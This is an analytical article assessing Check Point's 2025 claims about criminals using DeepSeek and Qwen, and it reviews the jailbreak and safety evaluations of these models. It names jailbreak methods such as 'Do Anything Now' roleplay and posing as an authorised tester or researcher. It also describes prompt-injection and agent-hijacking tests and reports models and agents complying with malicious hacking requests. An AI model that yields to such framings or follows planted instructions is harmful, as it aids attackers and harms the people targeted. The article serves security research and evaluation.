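# Check Point Research on criminal use of DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025

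## What Check Point reported in early 2025

DeepSeek and Qwen are families of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A Chinese start-up of the same name makes DeepSeek, and the Chinese technology group Alibaba makes Qwen. In February 2025 Check Point Research, the threat-intelligence arm of the Israeli security company Check Point, reported that criminals were switching from ChatGPT to these models to write malware and fraud tools, and that the models had little to prevent such use. The report was a short blog post with a few screenshots.

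Check Point's report came out when both names were in the news. DeepSeek (2025) released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, on 20 January and said it performed on a par with OpenAI's o1. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on 28 January, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba unveils Qwen 2.5-Max AI model, saying it outperforms DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Check Point presumably meant these January releases when it wrote of the models' "launch", since both families already existed (the Qwen series goes back to 2023).

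Whether such a model is hosted or self-hosted matters a good deal for crime. A hosted model runs on someone else's servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The host can filter requests, keep logs and ban accounts. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it. It is self-hosted when users run it on their own or rented machines, outside the developer's view. Companies host open-weight models too. DeepSeek released R1 both ways on the same day, publishing the weights under a permissive licence and opening the model to the public on its website.

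Safeguards are the refusals trained into a model, the filters around it, and the provider's monitoring and bans, all meant to stop misuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. An uncensored model is a copy of an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses.

### The February post

Check Point's *CPR Finds Threat Actors Already Leveraging DeepSeek and Qwen* claimed that criminals were "quickly shifting" from ChatGPT to the new models. It also claimed that DeepSeek and Qwen had minimal restrictions, whereas ChatGPT had benefited from two years of investment in anti-abuse measures, and that this drew a surge of interest from attackers of all levels, especially low-skilled ones, who run existing scripts and tools without much idea of how they work.

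Check Point offered four examples rather than the different kinds of evidence these three claims need. Showing a shift requires counting users before and after. Anyone with an account and a list of harmful requests can test how well the models resist misuse. Showing that the models especially appeal to beginners requires knowing who is making the requests.

Check Point wrote that threat actors (the people or groups behind attacks) "have been reported" using Qwen to make infostealers, malware that collects passwords, session data and other personal information from an infected machine. It did not say who had reported this. The company published no sample, so outsiders cannot tell whether the malware worked or how much of it Qwen wrote.

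Another was a screenshot of criminals sharing jailbreaks for DeepSeek. One of the methods, "Do Anything Now", asks the model to play a character without rules. ChatGPT users had already been sharing it for about two years.

Check Point also found several discussions of how to use DeepSeek to get past banks' anti-fraud checks. The company thought these could lead to significant theft, but it did not name any bank or cite any actual theft.

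The last example doesn't fit the headline well. Criminals were using ChatGPT, Qwen and DeepSeek together to fix and improve scripts for sending mass spam, so they had added two models while still using ChatGPT. None of the four examples shows anyone leaving ChatGPT, since the other three don't mention it.

### What Shykevich added in Vienna

Sergey Shykevich, who manages Check Point's threat intelligence group, gave a fuller account at the company's CPX 2025 conference in Vienna. He told Infosecurity Magazine that criminals were "rushing" to test the Chinese models and seemed to experiment most with Qwen, although DeepSeek got more press (*Cybercriminals Eye DeepSeek, Alibaba LLMs for Malware Development*). He also said that a single cybercriminal had made the infostealer, whereas the blog post refers to "threat actors" and "infostealers" in the plural.

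Shykevich gave a more modest account of the models' abilities than the post did. He said most were "not great" at malware development. He expected them to improve because companies like OpenAI were investing heavily in programming ability for their legitimate customers, and the same improvements would help criminals. Commercial providers would then probably add guardrails against malicious programming, and new versions of open-weight models would give malware developers an efficient alternative.

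The post describes a rush already under way to models with weak safeguards, while Shykevich was forecasting what would happen once models improved and the commercial ones became stricter. His list of open-weight alternatives included Meta's Llama alongside DeepSeek's R1 and Qwen, so the worry applies as much to an American model as to the Chinese ones.

His example of AI-assisted crime was FunkSec, a ransomware group, which encrypts victims' files and demands payment to restore them. Check Point Research published *FunkSec* (2025) on 10 January, ten days before R1 was released. The group had listed more than 85 victims in December 2024, more than any other ransomware group that month. Check Point's researchers doubted that the number was meaningful because much of the leaked data came from older hacktivist campaigns. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that none of the listed victims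 had publicly confirmed an attack.

The signs that the group used AI were fairly persuasive. Its scripts carried long comments in perfect English, while its members wrote very basic English everywhere else. The group also linked its ransomware to AI agents, and it had released a chatbot for malicious work, built on a commercial chatbot platform. The ransomware's code was clumsy and called the routine that encrypts a folder and its subfolders from five different places. Even so, Shykevich said his team had tested the ransomware and it worked. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2025* (2025), the group's leader later said AI powered at least 20% of its operations, but this was a boast that nobody can check.

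FunkSec, an inexperienced crew, had produced working ransomware with AI help before either of the January models existed. Check Point did not identify which language model helped write the code. The new models made a difference to groups like this only if they enabled something beyond what FunkSec had already done.

### What the screenshots can show

The February post was much less detailed than the FunkSec report. For FunkSec, Check Point Research explained the program's code and published nine file hashes, digital fingerprints that other analysts can use to find the same files. In February, the company gave no counts, model versions or malware samples, and identified no victims.

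A forum screenshot shows what someone posted, but not whether the code ran, and forum users themselves are often unimpressed. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of AI discussions on cybercrime forums, reproduces an exchange from early 2025. One user had posted a tutorial on using DeepSeek R1 to disguise malware from Windows' built-in antivirus. Another replied that if this was the next generation of malware, a threat analyst could do the job in an hour a day. Without the reply, the tutorial would look much like Check Point's examples.

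Forums also give a skewed picture of who is using AI. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) acknowledged a year later that most of the observable evidence comes from relatively unsophisticated people, and that capable attackers leave far fewer traces. A collection of forum posts will therefore include many low-skilled users, whichever model is popular. The claim about special appeal to beginners may be right, but this method would have led to it even if it were wrong.

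More importantly, Check Point did not specify which models the criminals used or how they ran them. This matters a lot for Qwen because Alibaba published the weights of some versions but not others. The table draws on DeepSeek's release notice, the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), and a February 2025 announcement in which Alibaba (2025) described Qwen2.5-Max as proprietary.

| Model | Weights public in February 2025? |
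| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5, seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen2.5-1M | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus | No, hosted by Alibaba |
| Qwen2.5-Max | No, hosted by Alibaba |

It is unclear from Check Point's post whether the criminals used Qwen and DeepSeek through hosted services or downloaded the models. If they used Qwen2.5-Max, the Qwen model then in the headlines, their requests went to Alibaba's servers, and Alibaba could in principle have logged them and closed the accounts. In that case, open weights would have played no part in the misuse. If they downloaded one of the smaller Qwen models, nobody was monitoring their use.

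Check Point's post did not mention open weights. That part of the argument comes from Shykevich's interview and from the *AI Security Report 2025*, which the company published in April and which still had ChatGPT as the criminals' favourite. In the report, Check Point called DeepSeek and Qwen "open-source" and listed their attractions as accessibility, minimal usage restrictions and free tiers. Someone who has downloaded the weights has no use for a hosted service's free tier, so even in April the company seems to have been thinking at least partly of hosted use.

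### "Uncensored versions of ChatGPT"

Check Point wrote in its post that "uncensored versions of ChatGPT" were already available in various repositories on the internet, and predicted the same for DeepSeek and Qwen. The claim about ChatGPT cannot be literally true, because OpenAI had never published ChatGPT's weights, so there was no copy for others to alter and upload. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) described them as its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, which was released in 2019.

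Check Point may have meant collections of jailbreak prompts, or services that pass a user's request to ChatGPT with a jailbreak attached. It may also have meant other models altogether. Criminals use the name loosely themselves: Hughes and colleagues quote the apparent developers of one much-publicised crime chatbot, who called it nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT and in the same statement said that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model unconnected with OpenAI. Uncensored models of that sort were certainly easy to find. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 of them on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. (Their count is broad. It takes in some models that never had safeguards to remove.)

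Check Point expected uncensored copies of DeepSeek and Qwen to appear because it thought the same had happened with ChatGPT. That was a mistake, since ChatGPT's weights were not public. Correcting it makes the prediction stronger, because anyone could download and alter the weights of R1 and most Qwen2.5 models.

### Why anyone needed a jailbreak

The post's evidence on safeguards is also mixed. People share jailbreaks because plain requests fail at least some of the time. Check Point Research's *10th February* (2025), the company's weekly bulletin, described criminals using them to override "built-in security restrictions". The April report describes another case, in which a forum user got around DeepSeek's content filters and obtained code for stealing credentials by presenting the request as academic research.

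DeepSeek's safeguards may still have been weak. A model can refuse a plain request but comply the first time the request is disguised, and perhaps this is what Check Point meant by "little resistance". But Check Point did not measure how often DeepSeek refused plain requests or how easily jailbreaks defeated its safeguards, and it did not compare DeepSeek with ChatGPT on either measure. The April report also documents criminals trading ChatGPT jailbreaks on the same kind of forum, so the existence of DeepSeek jailbreaks does not show that DeepSeek was easier to misuse. Finding out would require controlled tests that give each model the same requests.

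### Who was reporting, and who repeated it

Check Point sells defences against the threats it describes, which gives it a reason to favour alarming interpretations. Its FunkSec report ends by recommending one of its products, and Check Point Research's *Exploring the State of AI in Cyber Security* (2025) explains that the research behind the April report drew partly on data from another of its products. But the company does not always choose the alarming interpretation. Its analysts cast doubt on FunkSec's victim list, and when the sellers of one infostealer advertised AI-powered text recognition, Check Point Research found that it relied on older machine-learning techniques.

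The trade press mostly repeated the February post but made its claims stronger. GBHackers' *Hackers Exploit DeepSeek & Qwen AI Models for Malware Development* (2025) said that the two models had become a "preferred choice" over ChatGPT, that both had produced infostealers, and that criminals were getting past banks' checks, when Check Point had reported only talk of doing so. Candid.Technology's *Cybercriminals shift to DeepSeek and Qwen for malicious activities* reused Check Point's screenshots and reported jailbreaks for Qwen as well, though Check Point had shown them only for DeepSeek. Neither outlet added its own reporting. Infosecurity Magazine questioned Shykevich, who was more cautious about the models' abilities than his company's post had been.

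## Whether criminals moved to DeepSeek and Qwen

Check Point's statement that criminals were shifting to the Chinese models could mean that some criminals had tried them, that many now used them, or that the models had replaced ChatGPT. A few well-documented cases are enough to show that some criminals tried them. Showing that many use them requires counting users or attacks in a sample that wasn't chosen because DeepSeek or Qwen appeared in it. Replacement is the hardest to show because it requires counting use of ChatGPT and the Chinese models in the same population of criminals before and after the supposed shift.

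Nobody seems to have published before-and-after figures. The available evidence is Check Point's rankings, one large leak from a ransomware group, a count of files, and a growing number of hacking cases in which investigators could see which models the attackers used.

### Check Point's rankings

In its April 2025 report, Check Point Research still ranked ChatGPT first, together with OpenAI's API, and described Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude as quickly gaining popularity. It said the launch of DeepSeek and Qwen was changing the landscape. The company gave no figures, so the ranking is its analysts' impression. Their February claim of a shift was also an impression, so anyone who trusts it should also trust their April judgment that ChatGPT was still ahead.

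A year later, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) ranked the ways criminals get access to AI. Most commonly, they abused commercial models through their own accounts or stolen ones. The report called self-hosting "more aspirational than practical". Services built for crime, such as WormGPT, had risen and then declined as users found them technically weak. Stealing accounts has become a business of its own. One campaign collected AI login details for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other providers from more than 30,000 files that developers had accidentally exposed online.

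This ranking shows that most criminals use models on somebody else's servers, but it doesn't show whose, so it doesn't put ChatGPT ahead of DeepSeek. Check Point's examples of commercial models are ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but elsewhere in the chapter it calls DeepSeek and Qwen "Chinese commercial AI tools". Someone who types a request into DeepSeek's website is therefore using the most common route, just like someone who uses ChatGPT. Qwen is also Check Point's first example of a model that criminals host themselves.

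Check Point Research found that forum discussion of self-hosting had grown steadily, but most of those who tried it had gone back to commercial tools. This counts against one version of the February story, in which criminals leave ChatGPT for uncensored models on their own machines.

The company also wrote that attackers tend to move to whichever mainstream tool has the weakest safety rules. Several of its own cases don't fit this very well. A Russian-speaking developer used ChatGPT to write and debug Windows malware. A Russian-linked group built malware for use against Ukraine with ChatGPT and Gemini. EvilTokens, a phishing service that criminals rent, uses Meta's Llama to search stolen mailboxes and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to translate. These people could get past the safeguards on the tools they used, so they didn't need the tool with the weakest ones.

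### The Gentlemen leak

The best evidence about organised criminals comes from The Gentlemen, a ransomware-as-a-service operation. Its administrator supplies ransomware and infrastructure, while affiliates break into victims' networks and keep 90% of the ransom. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) reports about 332 victims on the group's leak site in the first five months of 2026, the second-highest total among groups that list their victims. Victims who paid quickly probably never appeared there.

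On 4 May 2026 the administrator acknowledged on underground forums that someone had leaked an internal database. A seller was asking $10,000 for the data and released samples to attract buyers. Check Point obtained about 44 megabytes of what seemed to be a 16-gigabyte set, including conversations among nine accounts.

The administrator, who goes by zeta88, said he had built the group's management panel in three days with AI-assisted coding, but that you still need to understand what you are doing and correct the code. He named DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi (a model from the Chinese company Moonshot) and something called "Emi" as the most effective models for his purposes, mainly programming and technical questions. He also suggested adding more Chinese models and told affiliates to look up technical details with AI instead of asking in the group's channel.

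A couple of months later a member called qbit recommended a model that ran on "Qwen 3.5 with all barriers removed". Another, Protagor, wanted a self-hosted uncensored model to sort through stolen data, but admitted he had no idea how to set it up.

The cyber-intelligence company KELA read the same leak separately. Its report, *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026), dates the chats from 7 November 2025 to 30 April 2026 and agrees with Check Point on the main points about AI: the three-day panel, the Chinese models for coding, and the unrestricted Qwen. KELA adds that qbit recommended Huihui-Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-abliterated, an uncensored copy of one of Alibaba's open-weight models, and that Protagor's idea was to rent graphics processors from a cloud marketplace and have Qwen 3.5 go through hundreds of gigabytes of victims' files. Neither company reports that anyone did this. KELA also lists Baidu's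 model Ernie where Check Point has "Emi", so "Emi" is probably a misreading.

The two companies disagree on other matters. KELA counted 328 victims, about a tenth of all publicly claimed ransomware victims in the period, and believed that hastalamuerte was a broker who supplied the group with access to networks. Check Point thought he was very likely zeta88. The disagreement suggests that each company did its own analysis. Both relied on the same partial leak, though, so KELA's account can be used to test Check Point's interpretation but doesn't add independent evidence.

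Check Point's annual report gives a simpler account of the case than its original May analysis. In the annual report, the company wrote that the group preferred "less-restricted" Chinese tools and that the group's real question was which commercial tool had the weakest guardrails. In the May analysis, it attributed the preference to zeta88 himself, who gave effectiveness as his reason. Qbit made the remark about refusals, and he was discussing an altered open-weight model. If zeta88 liked DeepSeek because it wrote good code, weak safeguards don't explain his choice.

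Availability could also explain it. The group's members wrote in Russian and discussed cashing out through a Russian bank. Bukhteyev pointed out in *Browser-Only Ransomware* (2026) that DeepSeek is accessible in regions where other leading models face regulatory or commercial restrictions.

The leak is far better evidence than the February screenshots. It shows a busy and profitable criminal group choosing Chinese models for ordinary work. It doesn't show a move away from ChatGPT, because the chats begin in November 2025 and neither company reports what the members had used before. The 332 victims also can't be attributed to AI, because the group broke in through VPN devices, firewalls and stolen passwords, using conventional hacking tools. AI mostly helped with programming and looking things up.

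### The count of DeepSeek files

An article by Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research contains the largest number anyone has given for criminal use of DeepSeek. The company analysed nearly 3,000 files "attributed to DeepSeek" that had appeared in public telemetry over the previous year. It classed 1,383 of them, about 46%, as malicious or dangerous, either because antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged them or because of what the source code contained.

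The 46% is the malicious share of the files in the security telemetry, not of everything people do with DeepSeek. Security telemetry mostly picks up files that a person or a product had some reason to check, and hardly anyone submits a harmless script, such as one that renames photos. Suppose DeepSeek's users produced a million scripts, of which 1,000 were malicious. If 460 of the malicious scripts and 540 of the 999,000 harmless ones reached the telemetry, the sample would be 46% malicious, although the true share was 0.1%. The actual share could be higher or lower than 0.1%, and it can't be calculated from the 46%.

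The word "attributed" is also a problem, because Bukhteyev never explains how the company linked the files to DeepSeek. In its 2026 report, Check Point Research wrote that AI's part in building malware is invisible after the fact, and that nothing in the finished code of VoidLink, an attack framework that one developer wrote with AI, showed that AI had been used. If the files carried DeepSeek's name in a filename or a comment, the sample consists of code that nobody tidied up, and it will contain a lot of beginners' work. If the company instead judged by style, some of the files will be misattributed, and the company gives no error rate.

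Even if every file were attributed correctly, the count would be weak evidence of a shift. The company published no comparable count for ChatGPT or Claude and no breakdown by month. It counted files, not people, so a few users could account for many of them. The "dangerous" files could also include security testers' tools and students' experiments. The file that Bukhteyev studied most closely was a web page meant to encrypt visitors' files, and it didn't work reliably. He found no evidence that attackers had used the technique.

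What remains is still worth something: if the attribution is roughly right, people have got DeepSeek to write harmful code hundreds of times.

### State-linked groups and lone hackers

Much of the detailed evidence of DeepSeek and Qwen being used in real attacks concerns spies and individual hackers, not organised crime. This evidence needs separate treatment because their motives differ from those of criminal groups. For example, Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled companies from its services, so a hacking contractor in China has a reason to use DeepSeek that a fraudster elsewhere may not have.

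The earliest case came in July 2025. CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), a notice from Ukraine's government computer emergency team, describes emails to government bodies that appeared to come from a ministry official and carried malware called LameHug. The malware sent fixed descriptions of what the attackers wanted to Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which turned them into commands to collect system information and gather documents for theft from the infected computer. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, which SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) describes as controlled by Russia's special services.

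The attackers called Qwen through Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models as well as distributing them, so they neither ran the model themselves nor used Alibaba's servers. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security company Cato Networks had found about 270 Hugging Face access tokens in use, perhaps so that blocking one account wouldn't disable the malware. Check Point's 2026 report treats LameHug as closer to a proof of concept than to something attackers use at scale.

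In July 2026, Unit 42, the threat-research team at Palo Alto Networks, described a lone Chinese-speaking hacker who had connected DeepSeek to an open-source agent framework and gave it orders over Telegram. In the session that Unit 42 recovered, the agent picked a vulnerability, found 84 systems that might have it, and stopped when the only vulnerable one was configured safely. It then chose a more widely used product on its own and found three outdated installations, but failed again because they required a login. None of the autonomous attacks fully compromised a target, but in manual attacks the hacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

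This is the closest thing to a documented case of someone ending up with DeepSeek because its safeguards were weaker. Unit 42 thought that controls on Western models had "likely" led him to the most permissive model, and OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused requests and disabled an account it believed was his. The evidence on Claude is weaker because his surviving Claude Code history contains only connection tests and similar housekeeping. Like LameHug's operators, he used a hosted model, which he reached through DeepSeek's own interface.

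Other attackers combined Chinese and American tools. Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes intrusions into government systems in Afghanistan and Thailand and into two companies in Taiwan. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran the commands and kept the sessions going, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro model did the reasoning. Hunt.io called this a two-model split, but users can connect Claude Code to another company's model, so the description would also fit DeepSeek running inside Claude Code without any Claude model.

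TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, made the boldest claim about scale. It told Bloomberg that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing tasks to AI (Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026)). The article gives no counts or dates for the comparison, and AI may not have caused the increase. TeamT5 also said it couldn't always identify the model, so it would be wrong to credit the whole increase to DeepSeek.

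TeamT5's more specific observations are more useful. In the full text, which NDTV ran as *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, the firm says it obtained scripts and logs showing that these groups used DeepSeek throughout their operations. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, called DeepSeek the "AI of choice" for Chinese hackers because it was fairly powerful and had very low guardrails. He also said that Western models were "highly sought-after" but took much more effort to bypass. By this account, many of the hackers would prefer Claude or ChatGPT, and some use them. TeamT5 described one group that posed as an engineer doing security tests to get Claude Code to help it move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems.

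CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in October 2026 on four hacking groups that had attacked targets including health care organisations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article. One group worked in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. The groups used mostly Claude, along with some of DeepSeek's open-weight models, and often got past the safeguards by claiming that the work was authorised testing. The Russian- and Indonesian-speaking groups showed less technical skill but still broke into several targets. Check Point's February post had said that weak Chinese safeguards would especially attract low-skilled attackers, but the four groups CrowdStrike examined mainly used an American model.

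The second finding concerns Vapor Panda, a China-linked espionage group. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group used an AI agent framework with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations, with extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. This campaign was much more serious than the failed autonomous attacks Unit 42 had described three months earlier.

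### What investigators can and cannot see

Which model looks popular with criminals depends a good deal on the source of the evidence. Forums mostly show unskilled users, as Check Point has acknowledged. Check Point Research also wrote that much of what is known about the abuse of commercial models comes from the AI companies themselves, and named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. These companies see only their own platforms, so they find misuse of Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. Unless DeepSeek and Alibaba publish similar accounts, any tally of known cases will understate criminal use of the Chinese models.

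Self-hosted models are even harder to observe, and analysts may learn of their use only when somebody leaks a chat or leaves a server open. A large shift to self-hosted Qwen could have happened without leaving much trace, so the lack of evidence for one is only weak evidence against it. A source's focus can also make the use of Chinese models look more common than it is. TeamT5 follows Chinese state-linked groups, so it will naturally come across a lot of DeepSeek use.

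Evidence from servers that attackers leave open by mistake avoids some of these problems. Whoever finds such a server can see the attacker's tools, whichever company made them. This evidence over-represents careless attackers, but that probably distorts the picture of which models attackers choose less than relying on what one AI company can see.

| Case | Attackers | AI tools | How investigators learned of it |
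| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Gentlemen | Ransomware group | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi | Leaked chats |
| LameHug | Probably Russian state | Qwen | Malicious emails to officials |
| Unit 42's case | Lone hacker in China | Mainly DeepSeek; tried Western and other Chinese tools | Exposed server |
| Hunt.io's case | Suspected Chinese operators | DeepSeek with Claude Code | Exposed servers |
| CrowdStrike's four groups | Groups working in several languages | Mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | Exposed servers |
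| Vapor Panda | China-linked espionage group | DeepSeek and another commercial model | Exposed server |

DeepSeek appeared in all four exposed-server cases, and each time investigators also found another company's AI tools, much as with the spammers in Check Point's original post. Four cases can't establish any model's share of criminal use, especially when DeepSeek's involvement helped make them newsworthy. Attackers have clearly added the Chinese models to what they use, and some prefer them, but there is still no good evidence that they stopped using the American ones.

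## Whether the two models had weaker safeguards

Check Point's claim that DeepSeek and Qwen offered little resistance to misuse could refer to four properties. A model may refuse a plainly harmful request, such as one for ransomware. It may keep refusing when the user adds a jailbreak. It may ignore instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email or web page it is processing (prompt injection). The company hosting the model may also notice misuse and close the user's account. These properties need separate tests because a model can do well on one and badly on another. DeepSeek's models, for example, have mostly refused plainly harmful requests but complied when a jailbreak was added.

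### A prompt-injection test in a story about malware

Infosecurity Magazine's February 2025 article on criminals and Chinese models quoted Shykevich on malware, then reported a test by Donato Capitella of the security firm WithSecure. He found that DeepSeek's R1 lacked basic protection against prompt injection and did poorly on Spikee, a benchmark his firm had launched on 28 January. An earlier Infosecurity Magazine article, *DeepSeek's Flagship AI Model Under Fire for Security Vulnerabilities*, says the researchers were testing how well models distinguish data from instructions.

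Suppose a company uses R1 to sort its email, and an attacker sends a message with hidden text telling the model to forward confidential files. A model that does badly on Spikee is more likely to obey. This is a serious problem for the company, but it is unrelated to whether R1 will write malware on request. A criminal who uses R1 as an agent has the same problem, since a defender could plant instructions for it to find.

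### Cisco's jailbreak test

In January 2025, the American networking company Cisco and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania published the best-known jailbreak test of R1. They picked 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and ran a program that searched for a jailbreak for each one. The program found a working jailbreak for all 50, an attack success rate of 100%.

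Cisco wrote that other leading models had shown "at least partial resistance". Futurism reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 complied with 96% of the harmful requests, which means it resisted two out of 50. A model that complies with 95% of such requests would still have about an 8% chance of complying with all 50, so the test can't reliably distinguish R1 from Llama. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives rates of 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26% for OpenAI's o1. Readers commenting under Cisco's post pointed out that its chart showed GPT-4o doing little better than R1, and one put GPT-4o's rate at 86%.

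The American models therefore ranged from 26% to at least 96%, so "Chinese against Western" describes the results poorly. Llama and GPT-4o scored much closer to R1 than to o1. All these models are now obsolete, so the scores are mainly useful as a record of what criminals could choose from when Check Point wrote its post.

HarmBench also covers much more than hacking. Its categories include harassment and copyright violations, according to SecurityWeek, so giving out song lyrics counts as a failure just as writing a virus does. In *Proprietary Problems*, a later study of closed models, Cisco's Conley and Chang (2026) warned that attack success rates from single messages may not be enough to base security decisions on. They also tested longer conversations, and the models ranked in a different order.

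### DeepSeek's own figures

DeepSeek published a larger safety test in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the model. The results include scores collected in April 2025, so Check Point can't have seen those scores in February. Security Boulevard covered the results in *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) when the paper appeared in *Nature* that September.

DeepSeek's researchers wrote 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on subjects from discrimination to cybercrime. They asked each question plainly, then combined the questions with jailbreaks picked at random from a collection of 2,232. They used GPT-4o to judge the answers. They tested DeepSeek's models with and without the filter from its official service. The filter checks each exchange against a list of keywords and sends any matches to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, which determines whether to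 withdraw the answer.

| Model | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers with a jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |

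On plain requests, R1 without its filter was only slightly worse than GPT-4o. With jailbreaks it was far worse than anything else in the table. The filter removed nearly all of the difference, but it also rejected 87.3% of the jailbreak requests outright. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without the filter. DeepSeek doesn't say when it introduced the filter, so these figures don't show what safeguards a criminal using its website in February 2025 would have faced.

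The comparison isn't quite even, because the American models' scores include whatever filters their makers had in place. DeepSeek wrote that R1 did exceptionally well on illegal and criminal behaviour, but this is true only with the filter. Without it, 28.9% of R1's answers in that category were unsafe, the highest rate of any model tested.

GPT-4o's results depended heavily on the test method. It gave unsafe answers to 30.4% of jailbreak requests in DeepSeek's test and a reported 86% in Cisco's. Cisco's test was harder to pass because its program kept searching for a jailbreak that worked on each request, while DeepSeek attached jailbreaks at random.

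Outside researchers found the same weakness in 2025. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes the models as robust against direct harmful requests but vulnerable to jailbreaks. For *DeepSeek Deep Dive* (2025), researchers at Tenable, another security company, asked R1 to write a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. R1 refused, but they found the refusal trivial to get around. The resulting code didn't work because of four errors that R1 couldn't fix. The researchers also got some simple ransomware to run after editing it by hand. They tested no other model, so their work doesn't show that R1's refusals were weaker than ChatGPT's.

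In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini. But OpenAI's safeguard rejected 44.8% of the test inputs, apparently before they reached o3-mini. The comparison is a fair measure of what a user of OpenAI's service can get, but it is weaker evidence of how the two models would behave on their own.

### The US government's evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025. The DeepSeek models were R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Most of the 19 benchmarks measured abilities other than safety.

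When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested prompt injection against AI agents, which it calls agent hijacking. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those on leading American models to follow the planted instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over login details. Like WithSecure's test, the hijacking result matters to people who deploy DeepSeek's models but is little evidence of the models' appeal to criminals.

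There are reasons to be careful with these figures. The announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates", and the administration had asked CAISI to compare American AI with that of "adversaries". CAISI also ran downloaded copies of the models, so the test left out any protection that DeepSeek adds to its service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). But the jailbreak result is hard to attribute to politics, since DeepSeek's own researchers had measured 85.9% for the original R1 without its filter.

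CAISI's next DeepSeek evaluation, of V4 Pro in spring 2026, covered only capability and cost. CAISI tested safeguards again in July, in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covered an open-weight model from another Chinese company. The testers used 30 malicious hacking requests and whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with the jailbreak, and it seemed more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models in the comparison.

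GLM-5.2 didn't always need a jailbreak, though. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that required building working attacks on known software flaws, with no openly malicious purpose, and it refused none of them. Security professionals do this work legitimately and would have little use for a model that always refused it, but a criminal can ask for the same work without mentioning a crime.

### DeepSeek V4

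Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested V4-Pro for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, in *Security Stress Test*. The model blocked every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, but three kinds of jailbreak succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time. Someone had posted one of them on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro unchanged.

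The researchers used DeepSeek's official programming interface, not a downloaded copy with its protections removed. The result is hard to reconcile with the 4.3% that DeepSeek had reported for filtered R1. Perhaps the filter doesn't cover the programming interface, or the jailbreaks the researchers chose got past it when random ones had not. Either way, V4's users could not rely on the protection that DeepSeek had described for R1. FAR.AI did not test an American model alongside V4.

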